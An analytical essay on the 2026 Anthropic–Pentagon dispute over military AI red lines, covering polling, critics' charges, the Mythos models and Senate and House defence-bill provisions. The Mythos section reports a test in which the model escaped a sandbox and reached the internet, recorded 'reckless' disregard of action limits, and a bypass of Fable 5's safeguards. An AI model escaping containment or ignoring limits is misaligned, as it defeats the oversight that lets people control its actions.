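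| Change Research, 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters | What should happen if a company does not want the military to use its AI for certain purposes | 42% company decides, 23% they work out a compromise, 17% military may use it regardless |

Wiblin cites the YouGov result as evidence that the public wants these restrictions, and asks whether it is democratic to deny people what they want. The polls are evidence that Anthropic was not defying public opinion, but 44% is not a majority, and nearly a third of YouGov's respondents chose neither side. Only Morning Consult found majority support, and its question named surveillance and autonomous weapons, which most people dislike. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports a separate poll, conducted by Data for Progress for an advocacy group, in which 53% of voters thought the government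 should not be able to compel unrestricted military access. That result is stronger evidence of support for a right to refuse than for the red lines themselves.

Democrats and Republicans disagree sharply about who should decide. In YouGov's poll, Democrats favoured the companies by 64% to 10%, while Republicans favoured the military by 47% to 24%. The parties agree much more about the rule itself. Morning Consult found that 79% of adults, and 81% of both Democrats and Republicans, want a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Many Republicans apparently want a limit like Anthropic's but don't want Anthropic to impose it, which is close to Gantt's position.

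These were early and fairly uninformed opinions. In Morning Consult's survey, 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute. People may also support letting a company refuse without trusting it to govern AI. When Morning Consult asked whom people trust with decisions about AI, an independent scientific or ethics board came first with only 22%, and AI companies and the military got 14% each. In Anthropic's own survey, 15% of Americans said they trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

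None of the choices in the table included Congress, so the polls do not show which respondents support Gantt's position and which support Anthropic's. But Change Research let people answer "something else", and those who did often asked for congressional oversight.

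## The charges of moral posturing and inconsistency

Like much of the public, many commentators distrusted AI companies, but they objected to different things about Anthropic's refusal. Some thought the company was insincere and cared more about customers and investors than about limits on the military. Some thought it was inconsistent because it objected to two dangerous uses of AI while building other dangerous things. Others thought moral language was a way of claiming power, even when the speaker was sincere.

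These complaints need different evidence, though people often treat them as one. A refusal that costs the company money, for example, is some evidence of sincerity, but it does not answer the objection that the company should not have been deciding at all.

### Whether Anthropic meant it

Critics questioned Anthropic's motives before Hegseth's ultimatum. *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest* (2026), a RealClearMarkets commentary from 18 February, criticised the company for claiming to be uniquely able to stop machines from behaving badly while building the models most likely to fulfil its own worst predictions. D'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, made a similar charge in late November, when the company was heading for a trillion-dollar share listing. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai read Amodei's June policy essay partly as a way to build market confidence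 before that listing.

The timing of the risks and rewards is useful evidence against the charge of posturing. When Amodei refused, he knew that Anthropic would probably lose its Pentagon contract and that a designation could scare off other customers. A company that only wanted good publicity had less risky ways to get it. The rewards came afterwards. Suzanne Nossel, a former head of the writers' group PEN America who serves on Meta's oversight board, describes them in *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*. Claude became the most-downloaded free app in Apple's American store, with a reported million new users a day, while uninstalls of OpenAI's app rose by nearly 300%. But Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, so the new consumers did not obviously make up for the risk.

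Anthropic may still have had commercial reasons to refuse. Nossel reports that its employees were alarmed to learn that the military had used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and a company that competes for a small pool of researchers has to keep its staff. In *A cookie for Dario*, Dash (2026) wrote on the day of the deadline that companies may have many reasons besides moral ones for not selling to the Pentagon. He thought people could welcome a reasonable decision and still treat it as the least they should expect. Anthropic's motives were probably mixed, which doesn't make its moral reasons insincere.

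### Dobrygowski on moral claims and power

The title of Daniel Dobrygowski's *Silicon Valley's Moral Posturing Is an AI Power Play* (2026) makes it look like another attack on Anthropic's sincerity. Dobrygowski, a technology lawyer who used to lead work on governance and trust at the World Economic Forum, actually warns that it is "too easy" to dismiss the debate as marketing. His essay, published on 14 April, contains roughly this argument:

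1. The public no longer trusts the technology industry's promises, so its leaders now compete to appear morally right.
2. Whoever wins that competition may lock in answers to moral questions about AI, possibly for generations.
3. Those answers will affect everyone, so everyone has a right to help decide them.
4. Therefore democratic governments and the wider public should decide them, instead of a small group of executives and investors.

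As evidence of the loss of trust, Dobrygowski cites a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which 44% of people worldwide expected businesses to use AI in ways they approved of. In the United States and Europe, fewer than a third trusted business uses of AI. The Pew Research Center found that 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next two decades, while 35% expected a negative one. Dobrygowski thinks executives have responded by replacing utopian promises with moral claims. For instance, Alex Karp of Palantir talks about saving Western civilisation, and Elon Musk presents himself as a defender of free speech.

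He concedes to the cynics that Anthropic and Palantir still do business together, although partisans treat them as opposites, and that most of the chief executives in this moral dispute share the same investors and customers. But he thinks the moral questions would need answers even if every executive were posturing.

The surveys are good evidence of distrust, but weaker evidence that it changed how executives talk. Executives may use moral language simply because they think their products will change the world. OpenAI said at its founding in 2015 that it wanted to benefit humanity as a whole, and Google was telling its staff not to be evil long before most people soured on technology.

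Dobrygowski's most important claim is about lock-in, but he explains it less than his others. He compares moral decisions to business models, which become hard to dislodge once everyone depends on the same platform. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon is a poor example of this, because the Pentagon demanded an end to the red lines within two years, and OpenAI soon rewrote its surveillance clause. If anyone has locked in a moral position on military AI so far, it is Hegseth, a government official, whose "any lawful use" has spread furthest.

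The values that companies train into their models fit his argument better. Nossel describes the 80-page "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to make Claude safe, ethical, caring and wise. Hundreds of millions of people use AI models, and a few employees at each company decide how those models respond to moral questions. Nobody has to sign a contract accepting those decisions, and most users will never read them.

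Dobrygowski also says that some people in the industry fight regulation because they feel entitled to make the important choices privately. This doesn't describe Anthropic well, since it asks for regulation. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accuses the company of wanting rules that favour itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes his claim that it is running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". So critics treat both opposition to regulation and support for it as signs of a bid for power. Judging whether a company is making such a bid requires reading the rules it proposes and seeing whom they would bind.

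#### A reversal of the usual roles

Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham University and former adviser at the Federal Trade Commission, shares Dobrygowski's concern about who decides but not his optimism. Dobrygowski thinks religious and civic groups have a head start over executives because they have argued about technology and morality since the Industrial Revolution. Sylvain (2026), in *I’ve been studying Big Tech for a long time*, sees the Anthropic dispute as a warning. Officials normally require safety features such as seatbelts and companies have to supply them, but in this case a contractor insisted on safeguards and officials tried to remove them.

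Sylvain traces the problem to the 1990s, when internet pioneers persuaded Congress and the courts that online companies would serve the public best if the law left them alone. A 1996 statute, Section 230, still protects platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post. Sylvain thinks Anthropic was right to sue, but he fears that a company's terms of service will become the nearest thing to a constitution for digital life. He says a court has upheld the designation so far, but he leaves out Judge Lin's injunction.

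His other example of a company taking on too much authority is Claude Mythos Preview. He writes that the Federal Trade Commission told companies to protect against foreseeable security risks and did not leave it to them to judge those risks. Mythos is a better example than the red lines because no public body had to agree to Anthropic's choice of who would receive a model that can break into computers, whereas the contract terms needed the Pentagon's agreement.

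### What Mythos Preview could do

Binoy Kampmark, a lecturer at RMIT University in Australia, accuses Anthropic of inconsistency in *Putting The Calamity Makers In Charge*, an April essay on the New Zealand site Scoop. He writes that the company, having refused on principle to help with mass surveillance, "then goes on to create" its new model, Mythos Preview.

Anthropic says on its web page *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos Preview found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something it should prevent. One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, for 16 years.

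Mythos Preview improved even more at turning flaws into working attacks than at finding them. According to *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a summary of Anthropic's reports, the company's earlier model Opus 4.6 could turn a bug it had found in the Firefox browser into a working attack 1% of the time, compared with 72% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish.

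Kampmark describes a test in which researchers put Mythos Preview in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and told it to try to get out and report back. It escaped and reached the internet. Anthropic also recorded what it called "reckless" behaviour, in which the model seemed to ignore limits on its actions. The company described the model both as its best-aligned so far and as probably its riskiest. Kampmark finds this absurd, but both descriptions could be true, because a model that misbehaves less often can still be more dangerous if it can do much more damage when it does.

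Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair important programs before attackers could use other companies' models against them.

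Kampmark says Anthropic manufactures "the danger and the cure". He compares its reasoning to the case for the hydrogen bomb, which American officials built partly because they expected the Soviet Union to build one. He also dislikes a private company choosing which organisations get protection first. By October his emphasis had changed. In *Perilous surrender*, an article for the Australian journal On Line Opinion, Kampmark (2026) treats Anthropic's exclusion as a "hiccup" in the Pentagon's rush to use AI at nearly every level of its operations.

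Some critics made the opposite complaint about Mythos. Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*, reported in July that one specialist considered Anthropic's warnings about its own models "pure hype". Kampmark and this specialist can't both be right, because Mythos can't be both a terrifying weapon and a marketing invention. Masnick and Gellis, of the technology site Techdirt, offer a more moderate view. Masnick says people in the industry tell him the model is good and useful but "not magical".

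The US government's behaviour suggests that the capability was real. Novak (2026), in *It Sure Seems Like Pete Hegseth Is Losing His War Against Anthropic*, cites reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. According to the Financial Times, about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the agency, at least to customise the model. The NSA employs some of the world's best hackers, so it would have little use for a model that only sounded dangerous. The agency is also part of the Pentagon, which was still calling Anthropic a supply chain risk.

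### Two uses, not every danger

Anthropic's defenders reply to Kampmark that the red lines prohibit two uses of a model and were never a promise to avoid building dangerous models. The company's military policy, they argue, had always allowed offensive cyber operations, so Anthropic broke no commitment by building Mythos Preview or by helping the NSA use it to attack foreign networks.

The reply shows that Anthropic did not contradict itself, but it doesn't explain why the company prohibited these two uses and not others that seem similar. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models are unreliable. Yet Anthropic's legal complaint, which Nossel quotes, describes the company's beliefs as compatible with military use of Claude "including autonomously", and the uses covered in the complaint include offensive cyber operations. Unreliable software can do enormous harm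 in a cyberattack too. In 2017, the Russian malware NotPetya, aimed at Ukraine, spread across the world and disrupted shipping, drug manufacturing and some American hospitals.

Anthropic could answer that most cyber operations kill nobody and operators can often test an exploit before they use it. Those are good reasons to treat ordinary hacking differently from a weapon that selects its own targets. These reasons are much weaker for an autonomous attack on a power grid, which could kill people in hospitals and cold homes. A company worried mainly about unreliable models making lethal decisions would have reason to restrict some of those attacks too.

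The surveillance limit protects only Americans. A reader who commented on a copy of Amodei's February statement, *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, asked whether Anthropic thought mass surveillance of everyone else was "just fine". Amodei had partly answered this in January. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda illegitimate when a government uses them on its own people, but accepts more when a democracy faces an autocratic adversary. The distinction is coherent, because a government that can watch all its citizens can use what it learns to stay in power. But it does not protect the citizens of friendly democracies, whom the United States could also watch.

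Nossel's most specific criticism concerns what Anthropic told the public. She found that its published usage policy described only a narrow exception, for foreign intelligence analysis by selected government customers, and said the other restrictions still applied, including those on weapons and malicious cyber operations. But according to the complaint Anthropic filed in March, many of those limits did not apply to the military at all. Secrecy may explain some of the gap, but the company could have published the general categories without revealing any operation. Before March, anyone relying on the public policy would have thought Anthropic was much stricter with the military than it was.

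### Jobs, extinction and weapons

Scott Rutter, a retired army officer who commanded an infantry task force in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, makes a broader charge in Small Wars Journal's *Selective Virtue* (2026). Amodei has predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, but Anthropic keeps building and selling the technology. Rutter concludes that a company willing to cause that much foreseeable harm cannot claim moral authority over what the military does.

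The two cases differ in practice. Anthropic can remove mass surveillance from a contract and still sell Claude for other uses, but it has no comparable way to sell an office assistant that does useful work without ever reducing an employer's need for staff. Governments can also soften the harm of job losses with taxes and benefits, as Amodei has urged, whereas nobody can compensate a person whom a weapon has killed by mistake.

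Rutter has a better argument about competition. Technology companies often say that if they don't build something, a less careful rival will, and he points out that this happened when the Pentagon turned to OpenAI. If rivals' likely behaviour excuses Anthropic for automating office work, it seems to excuse giving the Pentagon what it wanted too. Anthropic can reply that it will compete on general capability but refuse certain uses even if rivals accept them. That is reasonable, but Anthropic would then have to admit that "someone else would do it" is not always a good enough excuse.

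Rutter also claims that Amodei asks for government action on jobs but never for public rules on military AI. This was wrong about surveillance when Rutter published his essay on 29 April, because Amodei's January essay had called for new civil liberties legislation, or even a constitutional amendment. Amodei became more explicit about weapons in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he asked for accountability rules for autonomous weapons, a ban on their domestic use, and an end to the loophole that lets agencies buy data from brokers.

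AI safety advocates accuse Anthropic of inconsistency for the opposite reason. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) argues that a company whose leaders admit a sizeable chance of human extinction has a duty to do everything it can to change the circumstances that make it race. He thinks Anthropic falls well short of that. If he is right, Anthropic should restrict itself more. Rutter's essay doesn't support looser limits on the military either, since he calls the company's concerns about both uses "legitimate" and wants an independent panel to set binding standards. Both men give Anthropic reasons to become stricter elsewhere without giving it any to drop the red lines.

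### The hypocrisy charge and the June shutdown

Anthropic's supporters were also accused of inconsistency. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that everyone who had wanted government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin, who has called for more public oversight of AI for years and opposed the Pentagon's measures, takes this to describe people like him.

Wiblin replies that Andreessen has reduced a complicated subject to a single scale running from less government control to more. Someone can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes. Wiblin also distinguishes the best procedure from the best outcome. A person may think cities should control planning and still oppose a mayor who uses that power to block all new housing. That person isn't a hypocrite, because they have to weigh two things they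 care about.

This is a good answer, but a company that praises regulation in general and objects to every actual rule could give it too. A company that says it accepts public limits should be able to describe in advance an order that it would dislike but still consider legitimate. Anthropic did something close to this in June, two days before the government gave it an order to which it strongly objected.

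On 10 June, Amodei proposed giving the government legal power to block or deter dangerous AI releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under the proposal, detailed in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), large developers would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Outside evaluators would review the results, and an agency could seek fines, stop further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

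At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes the order as the administration's first requiring an AI company to restrict access to a model.

Fable 5, built on Mythos for general release, had safeguards meant to block the most dangerous cyber abilities. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way round them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the method was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses. But it repeated that the government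 should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic's compliance with the order is weak evidence about its principles, since defying export controls can be a crime. Its objection is better evidence, because anyone can compare the order with the standards the company had published two days earlier. In the framework, these safeguards are options that lawmakers could combine.

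| | Options in Anthropic's framework | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for acting | A listed failing, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A reported way round Fable 5's safeguards; the letter gave no details |
| Outside check | The agency must go to court, or the developer can get a quick judicial review | No court approved it; the Commerce Department lifted it after 18 days |
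| Treatment of rivals | The same standard for all models of equivalent capability | Covered only Anthropic's models |

The order fell short on all three points, so Anthropic did not invent its objection in response to the order. But Anthropic wrote the standards, and some of them would make it hard for a government to act quickly. Under one option, the agency could not rely on its own assessment of the risk. The agency would need a finding by the developer or an independent evaluator, or a failure in the evaluation process. A report from Amazon's researchers would not have been enough by itself.

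The proposal's details give only limited support to Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture. The rules would apply to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research, so start-ups would be exempt. Fines would grow with worldwide revenue, and states could keep their own laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong. The proposal is also tougher than OpenAI's, under which the evaluator cannot block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). However, the largest companies would still find compliance easier than a rival that had just crossed the threshold.

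Neither the framework nor the June order covers military use of AI, which is not one of the four risks. Anthropic has therefore shown some willingness to accept public limits on what it releases, but it has not said whether it would drop a red line if Congress debated and expressly authorised one of the forbidden uses. It would be within its rights to refuse to sell for that use, but it could no longer argue that the law had not caught up.

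Masnick also saw inconsistency in some of Anthropic's opponents, noting that investors who had accused the Biden administration of wanting to shut down powerful AI models cheered when Trump did so with the June order. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. Kahn quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher: "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." If the warnings were marketing, they backfired, because they led the government to take Anthropic's newest products off the market days after the company had filed to sell shares.

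Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added more safeguards. They cleared Mythos 5 for American organisations, and MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic would coordinate with the government on giving it to other partners. The government's involvement partly answers Sylvain's complaint that Anthropic alone chose who received Mythos. But officials gained this role through an emergency order and private talks, rather than the statute that both he and Anthropic say they want.

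### What the motive changes

Anthropic's motives for refusing the Pentagon don't affect whether a ban on mass domestic surveillance is wise, even if the company had refused purely to win customers. OpenAI announced the same two red lines, and they can be judged without comparing Altman's motives with Amodei's. Whether they are good rules depends on how often autonomous weapons hit the wrong people, who answers for the mistakes, and what a government could do with detailed records of its citizens' lives.

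Motive matters more for predicting how long a company will keep a limit. A company that refused for the sake of its reputation will probably hold firm while customers and employees reward it. Sylvain, who has watched many companies abandon their principles when the incentives changed, asked in May why the public should trust Anthropic not to change its mind about surveillance, weapons or Mythos. The next month, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Its reason was that it had built new safeguards and spent weeks testing them with outside groups, including the American government. But Anthropic itself decided that the safeguards were good enough, only two months after it had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to release.

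Even if Anthropic is completely sincere, it might keep one red line longer than the other. A better model would make mass surveillance more dangerous, but it would weaken the company's technical objection to fully autonomous weapons. Nossel suggests a new version of Claude might be capable of powering such weapons in 12 or 18 months. Anthropic has not said how reliable a model would have to be, or who besides Anthropic would decide whether it was ready.

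## Do company limits delay public law or prompt it?

A limit that depends on Anthropic's judgment can change whenever that judgment does, which is the usual reason for preferring a statute. Gantt adds a less obvious one. He thinks a company's red lines make a statute less likely, because they remove the political pressure that would produce it. His displacement argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Congress protects civil liberties mainly after a danger becomes public and enough people demand action.
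2. When the government quietly accepts a supplier's limit, nobody protests, no legislator calls a hearing and Congress holds no vote.
3. People who would otherwise campaign for a statute have less to gain from one, because the contract seems to protect them already.
4. Therefore the pressure for a statute fades for as long as the contract lasts.

The public then relies on a contract that the supplier may be unable to enforce. Gantt concludes that "the illusion of protection is more dangerous than its visible absence".

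### The surveillance law of 1978

Gantt's evidence is the history of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In 1975 and 1976 the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry, exposed domestic spying by the CIA and the FBI. The public reacted, and Congress passed the act in 1978. Gantt adds that Congress amended it in 2008, after more domestic surveillance came to light, this time by the NSA.

The 1978 law fits his first premise well. The 2008 amendment is a worse example, because it gave a legal basis to much of the wiretapping that had caused the scandal and shielded the phone companies that had helped. Exposure got Congress to act both times, but the second law left the government with more surveillance power.

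Neither law tests the rest of the argument, because no private limit had served in place of a statute before it passed. The FBI is a closer case. In 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines that restricted the bureau's domestic investigations. Congress considered a statutory charter for the FBI a few years later but never passed one, and later attorneys general loosened the guidelines. The guidelines probably made a statute seem less urgent. This is the sequence Gantt fears, although the FBI's limits came from the government rather than a supplier.

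Gantt's second and third premises don't fit together very well, because a limit that nobody notices can't reassure the public. Anthropic's restrictions applied to the military's use of Claude from 2024, but they can't have reassured many voters. An unnoticed limit could still delay a law by preventing the abuse that would have caused a scandal, but that delay does little harm until the limit fails. His worry makes most sense when the public knows about a limit and trusts it, but the limit is weak.

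The 2023 White House pledge, which he also cites, comes closer to that description. Seven leading AI companies publicly promised to test powerful models before releasing them, and by 2025, he writes, most had quietly backed away from their promises. Congress passed no general AI safety law in that time. But it has also failed to pass many other technology laws when companies had made no such promises, so the pledge may have made little difference.

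Gantt also leaves out the company's incentives. A supplier that loses business over a limit has reason to want a statute, because a statute would bind its competitors too. Amodei's June requests for rules on autonomous weapons and purchased data are consistent with this.

### Limits the government rejects

The displacement argument concerns limits that the government accepts. The Pentagon publicly rejected Anthropic's limits, and Gantt concedes that the standoff "produced a spectacle". The rival hypothesis is that an open refusal puts the question on the legislative agenda. On this view, reporters explain what the military wants to be able to do, voters ask about it, and a senator who has long wanted a rule finds colleagues willing to listen. Both hypotheses could be true, since a public dispute might prompt legislation even if a quiet agreement would delay it.

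Publicity about a company's refusal probably does more to prompt legislation than the refusal itself. After the September 11 attacks, the phone company Qwest turned down an NSA request for its customers' call records. The public learned of this only in 2006, from a newspaper, so until then the refusal protected Qwest's customers but put no pressure on Congress.

### What the Senate committee approved

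In May and June 2026 senators introduced a group of bills on military AI. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes the group as one of the first serious attempts in Congress to set safeguards for the technology. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put many of the bills' ideas into its draft of the fiscal year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. The Arms Control Association traces most of the language to a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's Republican majority accepted that language into the base text.

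Section 1647 of the draft, as reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with appropriate human oversight. Commanders and operators would have to keep "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. According to Just Security, that means they must be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". They must also understand the context in which an autonomous weapon is operating and make sure its use is legal.

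These requirements are stricter than the undefined "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the Pentagon's current directive, but they are heavily qualified. The Pentagon would have to build in supervision, a way to stop the weapon and a manual fallback only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". Officials could argue that supervision isn't appropriate for a drone designed to hunt where jamming cuts every radio link, although such a drone is what worries people about fully autonomous weapons. Even the duty to operate within American and international law is listed among the things to do as far as practicable, though this may just be careless drafting, since the law applies anyway.

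Section 1647 also covers AI capabilities that are not weapons. The current directive leaves these out, so the Senate draft could bring a model that proposes targets under senior review for the first time. The directive requires three officials to sign off at each stage, but the draft requires only one. That official would be the under secretary for research and engineering, currently Emil Michael, or someone the secretary designates, acting in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Pentagon could keep the stricter process, but the statute wouldn't require it to.

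A verification would last three years and cover close variants of the system. Systems that the Pentagon approved or exempted under the directive would need a new review. Operators would train to identify targets by hand in case the AI fails, and could report doubts about a system without fear of reprisal. The Pentagon would keep a record of failures and near misses. Rocco's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* also lists privacy impact assessments among the safeguards. But the Arms Control Association points out that the draft gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

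#### Senator Kelly's amendment

The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" comes from Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former navy combat pilot. The committee adopted much of his stand-alone bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, as an amendment.

President Trump had just ordered the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying AI and to update the directive on autonomous weapons. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly's provision would effectively override that order by keeping humans involved in decisions to kill. This is partly right, because if the provision became law, the Pentagon could no longer drop the requirement by rewriting its own directive. But the provision's qualifications would give officials wide discretion over how much human involvement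 is practicable.

The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Despite his amendment, Kelly voted against the bill because of the bill's $1.15 trillion cost and the war with Iran.

### How the bans compare with the red lines

The draft also contains three outright bans. One forbids using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, a subject Anthropic's red lines did not mention. The other two cover the same subjects as the red lines, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) gives the key terms of both bans.

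| | Anthropic's red lines | The Senate committee's bans |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting of individuals in the United States |
| Tools covered | Claude | Any AI the Pentagon uses |
| Exceptions | Whatever Anthropic agrees to | No waiver, according to Just Security |

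The ban on weapons is much weaker than Anthropic's. It repeats the directive's standard, which already allows some weapons that select their own targets. The Pentagon wouldn't need a waiver, because it would decide what counts as "appropriate". One critic of an earlier bill with similar wording told Responsible Statecraft that the undefined word was a "loophole that's likely to render the proposed legislation meaningless". That criticism is slightly overstated, since a statute would at least stop the Pentagon from abandoning the standard.

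The earlier bill, Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, contained the same three bans but let the secretary of defence waive the one on weapons in "extraordinary circumstances". To do so, he would have had to show that the system made no more errors than trained people doing the same job. Removing the waiver made the committee's ban look stricter, but it also removed one of the few measurable standards in any of the bills. In early tests, according to Just Security, the Maven system identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Maven would clearly have failed Slotkin's test, but there is no way to tell whether it would have failed a test of "appropriate" judgment.

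The reviews in section 1647 have exceptions too. The Coons–Reed bill, which the committee largely followed, exempted weapons that the secretary considers "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, as long as people supervise them continuously and Congress doesn't object after he notifies it.

The surveillance ban is closer to Anthropic's red line and in some ways broader. It covers surveillance of individuals, not only bulk surveillance, and it protects foreigners who are in the United States. Because it limits how the military uses AI, it could also apply to location records that the Pentagon bought legally. But it would not protect an American living abroad, and a defence bill would not stop the FBI or the immigration authorities from doing the same thing.

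How much the ban would prohibit depends on its details. Read literally, it would stop military investigators from using AI to track a suspected spy on an army base, which Congress presumably doesn't want. Just Security says the draft bans "certain" domestic surveillance activities, and the Arms Control Association finds it less specific than the rival Democratic bills. A less specific ban leaves more to the Pentagon's own lawyers, who have interpreted the law on purchased data in the Pentagon's favor.

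If Congress passed either ban, it would also narrow the contracts of all the companies that accepted "lawful operational use" in May. Those companies agreed to whatever the law permits, so none of them would have to negotiate the change.

#### What the Senate draft leaves out

Just Security mainly criticizes lawmakers for concentrating on the final decision to fire. An officer might approve a strike after software has picked the person, studied his movements and recommended the attack. The bills specify little about how much time or information the officer needs for his approval to be meaningful, and they don't address the speed of targeting. The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 targets in 40 days of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, which it considers nearly unprecedented in modern conflict. If people have to check targets at that rate, they may formally satisfy a rule requiring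 human judgment while exercising little of it.

None of the Senate bills systematically requires the Pentagon to assess the likely harm to civilians before it deploys an AI system, or to investigate AI's role in strikes that kill them. The bills also concentrate on the law of war, which doesn't govern force outside armed conflict. Just Security gives the example of American strikes on suspected drug traffickers at sea, which have killed more than 200 people. Anthropic's red lines didn't address these issues either. Congress could pass both bans and still leave the military's most common uses of AI in targeting largely to the Pentagon's discretion.

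### The House version and the October bill

The House of Representatives took a lighter approach. In its bill, Section 1524, proposed by Sara Jacobs, would require the Pentagon to update its directive to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about using force. The update would have to address human responsibility, testing, training and record-keeping. Section 1502 would create a programme for reporting AI failures and vulnerabilities. Section 1089 would require a Pentagon group to write doctrine for autonomous systems. That doctrine would only have to comply with existing safety and legal requirements.

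None of the House provisions that Just Security describes is a ban, and none would match either red line. Section 1524 would improve on the current directive by covering targeting software that the directive omits. But the Pentagon would write the new rules and could presumably change them later, as long as they still covered the listed subjects.

In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced a bill on the most advanced commercial models. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights (the numbers that make a model work) and report any "concerning" behaviour, such as a model evading its safeguards. They would have 72 hours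 to report a national security incident, such as a theft of weights. The bill closely resembles section 1634 of the Senate's NDAA draft.

This bill regulates suppliers and puts no limit on what the military may do, so it matches neither red line. The Pentagon would learn far more about its suppliers without having to tell them anything new about how it uses their models, which is almost the reverse of what Anthropic wanted. The bill might still have helped in the Anthropic dispute. Officials who received regular reports on a model's security and behaviour would have had less reason to guess about sabotage, and a court could have checked their fears against the reports.

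### Where the defence bill stands

None of these provisions appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before for the same reason. House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification rules, but Senate Republican leaders said they did not have the votes to pass that act. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until that bill reached him.

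On 23 July the Senate withdrew its motion to take up the NDAA (BillTrack50, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) still compared the House's bill with the committee's draft because the full Senate had not passed a bill. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged lawmakers to include "robust guardrails" in the final text. The Senate Appropriations Committee's November budget summary, *Defense, 2027*, cites the NDAA by its Senate bill number rather than as a law.

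Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for more than six decades, often in December, so a compromise could still come quickly. Just Security wrote in July that at least some of the AI safeguards were highly likely to become law in 2026. That looks less certain now. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. Negotiators could also keep the House's softer provisions and drop the Senate's bans.

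Putting the AI rules in the NDAA attached them to a bill that Congress nearly always passes, but also to fights over the Iran war and voter identification. Many of the Democrats who wanted limits on military AI ended up blocking or opposing the bill that contained them.

### Whether the dispute caused the bills

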